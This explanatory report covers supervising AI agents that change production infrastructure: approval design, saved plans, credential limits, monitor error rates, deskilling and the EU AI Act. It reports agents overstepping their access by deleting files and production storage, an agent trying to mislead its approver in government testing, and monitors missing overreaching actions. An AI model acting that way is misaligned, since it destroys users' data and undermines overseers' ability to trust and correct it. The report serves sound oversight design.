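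These assessments normally happen face to face, which is difficult when the engineer is at home. In June 2026 the NRC proposed wider use of video, but with a trained person in the room with whoever is being assessed, to support the assessor. Pillsbury, a law firm, explains that someone watching remotely might miss physical signs such as the smell of alcohol. The shop can't send a trained observer to an engineer's home in the middle of the night.

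An organization could let any colleague with a reasonable concern suspend a supervisor's power to approve dangerous actions until the next day. Mistaken suspensions would be tolerable if another approver were available and the suspension went on no disciplinary record. A manager in a hurry could abuse this rule by declaring a cautious supervisor unfit and finding someone more agreeable. To prevent this, a suspension should remove only the power to approve, so that any refusal the supervisor has already given stands until a rested person has reviewed it.

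The agent should not have the power to suspend a supervisor who may be unfit. With that power, it could influence who reviews its own proposals, even without anything like bad intentions, if approvals happened to come faster after a change of supervisor. But it might reasonably tell the supervisor's colleagues, for example, that she has been answering requests for 18 hours.

### Watching the supervisor for signs of impairment

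The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives reason for caution about replacing some of these precautions with software that detects impairment from typing, eye movements or a smartwatch. Participants wore a Garmin watch, and neither heart nor breathing measures reliably distinguished the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect from those where they missed it. A second heart sensor, in their smart glasses, produced a signal too noisy to use.

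Eye movements gave conflicting results. Across all participants, people's eyes paused fewer times per minute during tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, their eyes paused about seven more times per minute in the successful task. An employer that used the overall pattern to judge an individual could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The experiment didn't test tired or intoxicated people, and severe drowsiness may well be easier to detect than a missed defect. But even a fairly accurate detector would produce many false alarms if supervisors were rarely unfit. Suppose a supervisor is unfit on 50 of every 1,000 nights, and the software flags 80% of those nights and 10% of the rest. It would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be false. It would also miss 10 nights when the supervisor was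 unfit, and a colleague who might otherwise have spoken up could assume that the software would have flagged the problem.

At that accuracy, a warning could justify asking a second person but not disciplining anyone. The NRC has proposed a similar principle for some new reactors, where scanners at an entrance might passively test for alcohol or drugs. Pillsbury explains that a positive scan would generally lead to a proper test and would not by itself justify a sanction.

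Privacy is a bigger problem for an engineer at home than for someone entering a reactor site. A watch that records her heart rate and sleep could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or how she spends her evenings, and an employer could use the data to decide whom to promote or dismiss. After an outage, the employer could also shift blame to her by pointing to a poor sleep score, even though she had been woken four nights in a row because of its own rota. She might then stop wearing the watch, or stop admitting when she was tired.

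If a company uses such software at all, the data should stay on the engineer's own device, which should send only a request for a second approver, without giving a reason. A simpler system would need no sensors. The company already knows the time, how long the engineer has been on call and how often it has woken her, so it can require a rested colleague without learning anything about her body.

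## How can approvals and technical limits be built so that less depends on attention?

Even a rested, careful supervisor can approve the wrong action if all she sees is a command. A better approval request gives her the facts she needs to judge the action, and technical limits can prevent or reduce a loss even if she approves the request without reading it.

### What the supervisor can see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 pointed out a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

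Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead automatically, often because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. At least six reports involved both problems. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and Codex asked for approval of a dense line of script that also checked that the file existed and searched it afterwards. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains.

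The user wasn't reading any prompts in the 80 cases, so clearer ones could not have helped directly. They might have helped indirectly, since Zhong and colleagues think people turn prompts off when there are too many and they explain too little. The study can't show how often people misjudge a prompt, because people rarely post about an agent that didn't damage their files. It does suggest that the well-known incidents ended unusually well, since 40% of the cases of harm or demonstrated attack with a known outcome were at least partly irreversible.

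A command may not contain the information a reviewer needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine way to remove old build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project folder determines what the command deletes. It might remove a few temporary files in one project, and the source code and its entire history in another. An approval prompt that shows only the command would look the same in both cases.

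Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated workspace with no network access and gives an AI approver a short report of what changed. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the workspace. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool the user had requested also destroyed a file, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command. When the approver saw only the command, 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the approver blocked 52% of the harmless ones. With the report, harm fell to 1% and the approver blocked none of the harmless tasks.

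The researchers hid the danger from the command text, so the benefit would be smaller with everyday commands. The approver was also a model, so the result doesn't show how much people would improve. But a person who sees only the command lacks the same information, however carefully she reads.

An action's effects are harder to show when it changes a cloud account. Caper can restore files in its own workspace, but it can't bring back a database that AWS has deleted. But a team can try a migration on a restored copy. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a migration command also deleted three tables, and the approver blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. For the online shop, the supervisor could compare the number of orders in the copy before and after the migration.

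### Approving a saved plan

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to encrypt the disk of the shop's order database. This sounds like a harmless improvement, but AWS can't simply turn on encryption for an existing database of this kind. To match the new configuration, Terraform would delete the database and create an encrypted, empty one. A saved plan lets the supervisor see this beforehand and prevents Terraform from running a different plan after she has approved:

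1. The agent edits the configuration and runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which saves the plan to a file called `tfplan`. The agent's credential lets it read from AWS but not change anything.
2. A separate program runs `terraform show tfplan` to turn the file into readable text. The plan marks the database "must be replaced" and ends with 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
3. The program calculates the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then builds the approval request from the plan and from AWS's own records.
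4. The supervisor approves or refuses, and the program stores her decision with the hash, her name and the time.
5. If she approves, a deployment service checks that the hash still matches and the approval hasn't expired. It then runs `terraform apply tfplan` with a credential that the agent can't use.
6. If another Terraform run has changed the state file since the agent made the plan, Terraform rejects the plan as stale, and the agent has to make a new one.
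7. Afterwards, the service runs another plan and checks that customers can still place orders.

The separate credential in step 5 is essential because Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for a "yes". If the agent had that credential, it could apply the plan without the supervisor.

The request might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the request | What the supervisor sees |
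|---|---|
| Effect | Deletes the production order database and creates an empty one |
| What nobody can undo | Loses every order since the last backup, at 2 am |
| Where | The shop's production account, with its number and the name of the state file |
| Evidence | This morning's test restored the 2 am backup, with 412,000 orders |
| What the approval covers | This saved plan only, identified by its hash |
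| Expiry | 30 minutes after approval |
| If nobody answers | The change does not run |

The supervisor would probably refuse after reading this. If she had seen only "Run `terraform apply` to enable encryption?", she might well have agreed. After a refusal, the agent could propose restoring a backup into an encrypted database, copying in the newer orders and switching the shop to it.

The program builds the request because the agent's summary may be wrong. An agent may also try to mislead the person approving its work, as one tried and failed to do in UK government testing described in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. AWS warns that showing reviewers only the proposed action makes review a formality, but it also advises against making them search raw logs. It recommends highlighting the main facts and storing the rest where the reviewer can open it. If nobody answers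 in time, AWS would normally block the action, but the request can also go to someone else.

A saved plan doesn't prevent every mistake. Terraform's check for stale plans relies on the state file, so it may not detect a change that a colleague has just made by hand in AWS's web console. A short expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the agent used the wrong state file, the saved plan will contain the same mistake, and the supervisor has to spot the wrong account or database in the request. The plan describes the database but not the orders in it, so the request must include the backup time and order count from another source.

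### Do people review plans more carefully?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts, according to Anthropic. People may think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series. The gap could also arise because people reject plans when they prefer another approach or want to add a step, whereas a routine command gives them little to disagree with. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that people catch more bad actions when they review plans. To test that, someone would have to plant the same dangers in plans and in prompts and compare how many people catch.

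The 3% figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Unlike a saved Terraform plan, a Claude Code plan describes the work in words, and the agent may do something else once it starts. Even if people read such plans more carefully, a company would still need a way to make the agent follow them.

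Sending more changes to outside reviewers may not help either. In its 2019 survey, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that formal approval by someone outside the team, such as a senior manager or a change board, was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Organisations that required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers.

This was a survey, so it can't show that the approvals caused the poor performance. A company might have introduced them because its changes kept failing. The survey also predates today's agents. But the result makes sense if outside reviewers know less about the system than the people who proposed the change. It is a reason to ask an engineer who knows the order database before asking a committee.

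### Limits that hold when nobody is paying attention

A technical limit works the same way whether or not the supervising person is alert. Each kind prevents only certain losses, though, so companies usually need several kinds.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A credential confined to one environment | An agent working on the test system changing production | A wrong change inside the environment where the agent is meant to work |
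| Deletion protection | A mistaken request deleting the whole database | The deletion of orders inside the database |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | One mistake destroying both the data and the backups | The outage, and the loss of orders newer than the last backup |
| Tested restores | The team discovering after a loss that its backups don't work | The original deletion, or a fault in a backup made since the test |
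| Automatic policy rules | Foreseen dangers, such as any plan that deletes a database | Harm for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Staged rollout | An obvious fault reaching every server | Faults that appear days later, or changes to a database that all customers share |

Restricting credentials would have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a token that could delete production storage. Surapani and colleagues would also check each action when the agent attempts it, because an agent with a valid credential can still do something nobody asked for. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the harmful cases with a known location affected something outside the project folder. Tighter access might have prevented many of these, but most of the cases with a known location happened inside the folder where the agent was supposed to work.

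Deletion protection similarly blocks a request to delete the order database but not a command to empty its tables. A credential that can change the database's settings may also be able to switch the protection off, so that permission should belong to someone else.

People tend to remove limits that obstruct ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could clear out some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 41 of the 290 reports, a sandbox either blocked legitimate jobs or left files inside it exposed. A limit should therefore be narrow enough that ordinary work can continue, and anyone who lifts it should do so for one job, after which software should restore it.

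A backup needs its own credential, preferably in a separate cloud account that the agent can't access. A live spare copy of the database isn't enough, because it stays up to date by repeating every change, including a mistaken deletion. The time between backups also matters. If the shop backs up at 2 am and loses the database at 11 pm, it has lost 21 hours of orders even if the restore works.

A restore test should look for recent orders in the database and compare their number with the day before, because checking only that the database starts would miss an empty one. The test should also record how long the restore took, because a supervisor who believes recovery takes 20 minutes may accept a risk she would refuse if she knew it took nine hours.

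Policy rules are only as good as the information they check. In 52 of the 290 reports, filters checked the wording of a command and missed its effect. Terraform can produce a machine-readable version of a saved plan that lists every object the plan would delete or replace. A rule that blocks any plan deleting a production database can check that list, whatever command or explanation came with the plan. Such a rule would have stopped the encryption change before anyone had to read it.

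Staged rollout means making a change in one place, checking the result and then continuing. If a bad setting breaks a web server completely, trying it first on one of ten servers affects about a tenth of the shop's customers for a few minutes, rather than all of them. The order database has only one live copy, but a team can still migrate it in stages by adding the new column, copying the data across, and deleting the old column a week later, once nothing uses it.

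Some software extends this idea to an agent's own files. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed so that the agent can undo mistakes, though no such system can undo the leak of a password. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the remaining changes because they were kept separate. In a larger test of YoloFS by Wu and colleagues, the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, which leaves the user a good deal to catch in the final review.

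### Having a second model review actions

Like a technical limit, an automated check doesn't tire, but it makes a judgement each time and can get it wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the check in Claude Code's auto mode. The check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

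The check starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower review of whatever the filter stopped. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. The slower review removed most of the false alarms but let more overreaching actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

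The sample has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tried artificial attacks, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text in outside material could redirect an agent, and none of 720 attempts worked against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks off, attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the models themselves seem to have provided most of the protection in that test.

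Wu and colleagues' test is more independent of Anthropic, and its results are less favorable to auto mode. It used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which ordinary programming requests can lead to damage. Under auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for the same agent with no approval step. On the 102 tasks with hidden damage, the harm rate was 62.7% under auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. When the researchers replaced auto mode's check with Caper inside Claude Code, the rate fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks.

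Wu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's checking model, so their figures may not apply to the product customers use. The runs without an approval step also used different surrounding software. The result is still plausible, because auto mode's check doesn't receive command output, so it is unlikely to detect damage hidden inside a tool.

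Whether a person should still review an action after the check depends on the stakes and on how many errors that person catches. In the earlier invented example of a database deletion, the expected loss without any review was $500. A check that misses 17% of wrong deletions reduces this to $85. A person who catches 80% of the remaining ones saves another $68, well above the $15 her review costs. A person who catches only 14% saves about $12, which is less than the cost of the review.

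This assumes that the person is just as good at catching dangerous actions that the check missed. That may be optimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers refused hardly any of the dangerous commands that the check had allowed. An engineer who opens the saved plan and the backup record has a better chance, because she has information that the check lacked.

In August 2026, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. By November, Claude Code was starting interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A company that wants to follow Anthropic's advice therefore has to change the setting or add its own approval step for production.

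### How two operations agents ask for approval

AWS and Microsoft both sell agents that investigate faults in live systems and can repair them. AWS DevOps Agent, which some AWS pages now call AWS Ops Agent, at first mainly investigated faults, and AWS advised customers to give it read-only permissions. According to its *Document history*, AWS added documentation on 25 August 2026 for "directed actions", which let the agent make changes at an operator's request.

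Three days later, Takayama (2026), an engineer at a Japanese consultancy, described trying them out in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. Takayama deliberately broke two demonstration systems, and the agent diagnosed both faults. It repaired a missing network route after Takayama clicked "Approve", but it could not restore a missing firewall rule because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that operation.

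| | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to cloud resources | An operator must approve them | An administrator must approve them in Review mode; the agent acts alone in Autonomous mode |
| Starting position | Cannot make changes until the customer sets up a role and enables them | Review for the agent as a whole, but Autonomous for new incident response plans and scheduled tasks |
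| What one approval covers | A named operation on one resource or a pattern of resources | The proposed action |
| Deleting databases, servers and similar resources | The agent refuses, even with approval | Possible if the agent's permissions allow it |

AWS's design relies less on the operator's attention. The role the customer sets up limits what the agent can ever do. Once the operator approves an action, AWS issues a temporary credential for only that operation and those resources. Takayama found that the standard role allows almost everything outside identity and account management, but the temporary credential is much narrower. An operator who clicks "Approve" without reading could still break the shop's network, but the agent would refuse to delete its database.

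An AWS approval can cover more than one action. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes an identifier that links the operator's decision to the paused request, but AWS also lets an approval be reused for up to four hours and cover every resource whose name fits a pattern. An engineer who gives such an approval at 1 am could be authorising a change that happens at 4:30 am, while she is asleep. For dangerous operations, a company should allow only single-use approvals.

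From 2 December 2026, AWS's documentation also covers mitigation plans that the agent runs one stage at a time, with ways to stop the work and roll back changes. The operator can therefore check the result of each stage before the next begins.

Azure SRE Agent gives customers more freedom, and its protection depends more on how they set it up. An earlier Microsoft post promised that, by default, the agent would never change Azure resources without explicit human approval. Microsoft's later documentation still calls Review the default, but the Autonomous setting on new response plans and scheduled tasks overrides it. A customer who sees "Review" on the agent's main settings page could therefore wrongly assume that a person will approve every repair.

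Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email or post a message in Microsoft Teams without approval. A company that wants a person to check these messages has to add its own control and set each response plan that affects production to Review.

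## Does supervising agents wear away the skill that supervision needs?

A saved plan and a tested backup help only a supervisor who understands what they show. Most engineers learned to read a plan by building and repairing systems themselves, and agents now do much of that work.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft, whose operators had become supervisors of automatic systems. Her argument has four steps:

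1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. The operator gets out of practice. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens.
3. When she does have to take over, something has already gone wrong. She needs more skill than usual and has less of it.
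4. The first supervisors learned by running the plant by hand. Later generations won't have had that chance.

Suppose the online shop has 100 incidents a year, ten of them difficult, and three engineers share them equally. Each engineer handles about 33, including about three difficult ones. If an agent takes over the 90 routine incidents, each engineer still gets a difficult one about every four months, but has no routine ones to practise on in between. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

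Companies often automate a decision because people don't make it well enough. Bainbridge called it an "impossible task" for those same people to judge whether the machine has decided correctly. This applies to only part of infrastructure work. For example, a supervisor can count the orders in a restored database without being better at migrations than the agent.

### Losing track and losing skill

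An engineer may also struggle to take over because she doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of awareness using a navigation task that an expert system, an early type of decision-making software, partly or fully automated. After the software failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the task to passively receiving information. A skilled engineer who has lost awareness this way might catch up after a quarter of an hour with the graphs, but that would not be enough if she had also forgotten how the database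 copies its data.

Pilots provide some evidence about which skills fade. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Werfelman (2015), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the pilots were still good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. According to AIN (2014), an aviation news outlet, pilots who relied heavily on the computers and let their minds wander were more likely to be rusty at these tasks.

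This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skills to deteriorate too. It also suggests that an engineer who no longer types commands has less to worry about than one who no longer works out what the system is doing. But the study was small, and a link between drifting thoughts and weaker skills doesn't show that one caused the other. An older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner cites, found that pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, though the shop's engineers would still see their system every day.

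### Experienced doctors on days without AI

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas before they become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres and 19 doctors there with an average of 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

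The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop.

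Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. But such systems usually increase detection in trials, so the patients or the working conditions may have changed, or the doctors may have begun to search less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

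| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after starting to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, with AI still in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

The Norwegian trial found no reliable change in unaided performance in either group, but the results for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall to roughly 23%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but become less attentive on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suspected that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

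An engineer who supervises an agent most days and occasionally has to work without it is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. However, their results are not settled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the study of those doctors.

### Skills that people never learn

The Polish doctors already had skills that they could lose, but a new engineer who starts work with an agent may never acquire the skills needed to supervise it. There is better evidence for this second problem because researchers can assign some learners to use AI and others to work without it.

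*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand secondary-school pupils. Those with access to a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on mathematics practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers. Anthropic supported the project. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

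The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, which could have been chance. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with it) and had to fix them.

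Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. The two who had it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

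The quiz came straight after the tasks, and the programmers had no reason to remember Trio afterwards. They were also trying to finish as fast as possible, as the researchers had asked. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less of the person, but the study didn't test an agent.

A company may find it harder to notice that newer engineers aren't learning than that experienced ones are losing skill. Senior engineers can supervise agents for years using what they learned before they had agents, and their experience may hide how little the newer engineers know. By the time the senior engineers leave, there may be nobody to teach their replacements.

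### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent requires attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and they say that extended use of AI weakens all of these. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can train agents on users' approvals, so if supervisors approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Supervisors will then look even less closely.

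The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, which can be quite different from supervising an AI that does it. An engineer who works out why each object in a Terraform plan has to change is practising something close to the skill she needs, while one who approves plans without reading them gets no practice. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that passive supervision does little to maintain or build skill.

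Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often over many steps. This is a good reason to think adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to do so.

Others may reply that some skills are safe to lose. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering the exact wording of commands will matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. An engineer who has used Terraform for years may have forgotten how to set up a network in AWS's web portal, and she is probably no worse a supervisor. On this view, she should spend her time learning to set limits for an agent and to decide what evidence it must show her.

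Which skills a supervisor needs to keep depends on what she would have to do if the agent were wrong or unavailable. If an outage cuts off both the shop and the agent, someone has to restore the database without the agent's help. Skills that predate agents also seem to help with reviewing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers caught more hidden defects, while experience with agents made no detectable difference.

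Neither side has enough evidence about infrastructure engineers. Those who fear a decline would need to follow engineers for months and show that the ones who use agents become worse at diagnosing faults or spotting dangerous plans. The claim that this loss is harmless would need evidence that engineers without recent hands-on practice still catch as many bad plans and can still recover a system alone. A company with enough engineers could test both claims by assigning some teams to start using agents before the others, then giving every team the same planted faults six months later.

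### Keeping in practice

Nobody appears to have tested the usual remedies on engineers who supervise agents, so the case for them rests on other work.

The simplest way to maintain the skill is to do some of the job by hand. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or a simulator where that was impractical. Inside Science reports that Casner's team recommends extra practice, and that some airlines encourage pilots to switch off the autopilot occasionally. At the shop, an engineer might diagnose every tenth routine alert herself before looking at the agent's answer.

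Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which could limit tiredness as well. The Polish centres came close to this, since their doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after it was introduced. If AI did cause the drop in detection, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The doctors probably lacked feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma seldom finds out at the time. Bainbridge thought people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and learning whether it worked.

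Rehearsing a recovery without the agent does provide feedback. A colleague breaks a copy of the order database, then times the engineer as she tries to restore it with the agent switched off. She finds out whether she can do it, and the team may find out that its instructions are out of date or that only the agent has access to the backups. The colleague shouldn't tell her beforehand what is broken. Nobody can rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined, as Bainbridge pointed out, so the aim is to practise investigating rather than memorise one repair.

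An engineer can also practise during ordinary approvals by predicting what a plan will do before she reads the agent's explanation. She might write down how many objects it will destroy, what customers will notice and which changes nobody could undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend predicting first mainly to keep people from being swayed by the agent's answer, but it should also help maintain her skill, because she can compare each prediction with the result. Alexey Grigorev spotted his first bad plan because he already knew roughly how many new resources to expect.

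The nearest test of this kind of practice is a trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. An agent could assess an engineer's predictions in the same way, although infrastructure work such as database migration has little in common with empathic communication.

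Predictions take time, and people may start making them carelessly. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking for a prediction on one important plan a day might therefore work better than asking for one on every plan.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving people who miss them a break, other work or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failures because operators would stop trusting it. The shop could plant errors only in rehearsals and reveal them straight afterwards, so that its engineers don't waste time looking for fake faults during a real outage.

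## Who answers for an action that a person approved?

Suppose an engineer at the online shop approves a plan that deletes the order database. Her colleagues might agree that she is responsible but mean different things by "responsible".

The engineer who approved the plan helped cause the loss, because the database would still exist if she had refused. The agent that proposed the plan, the colleague who let the deployment service delete production databases, and the manager who kept postponing the restore test also helped cause it. Whoever is accountable must explain the loss and put it right within the organisation. That may be a head of engineering who never saw the request. Whoever is legally liable can be made to pay compensation or a penalty. In many countries an employer is liable for harm its employees cause through carelessness at work, so customers would usually pursue the company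 rather than the engineer.

The approval log shows that the person who approved the action was one of its causes. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she could reasonably have acted differently.

### The oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. It places duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its two main articles on oversight place no duty on the person who oversees the system.

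Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the Commission's online edition of the Act, providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
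- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The last two would be demanding for an agent that runs infrastructure, because some deletions are irreversible and stopping a migration halfway may leave it in an unsafe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. An engineer whose manager overrules every refusal arguably lacks the authority, however well trained she is. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

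The AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but doing so may not achieve much here. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. In the engineer's case, her employer, not the agent's provider, decides how many requests she answers in a night. The paper also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid could fail and still followed it.

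None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change quickly, so many providers may not keep the exemption for long.

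### When infrastructure work counts as high-risk

Most of the work that cloud engineers give to agents will probably fall outside these rules. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions for the rules to apply, taken from the Commission's draft guidelines. The provider must intend the system as a safety component. The system must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. And the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity".

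The draft treats a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

| Setting | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and networks | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets, optimising a network or predicting its load |
| Road traffic | Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic flow without changing how the traffic is managed |
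| Water and gas | Acting as a pressure sensor in a water system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies that bear on load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand, or watching the grid's networks for cyber-attacks |

An agent that manages the shop's order database meets none of the three conditions. Even an agent that could delete the databases of ten thousand companies might not qualify, because it protects nothing physical. The category is based on the risk of physical harm, which is only loosely related to blast radius.

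The boundary is also unclear in places. Software that detects anomalies in a power grid's data is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions about critical functions, but not in another, where a human operator checks what it finds. Both descriptions could fit an operator deciding whether to shut down part of the grid. The July amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as automation and efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusts a water company's control servers to save electricity might therefore still count as high-risk if a bad setting could contaminate the supply.

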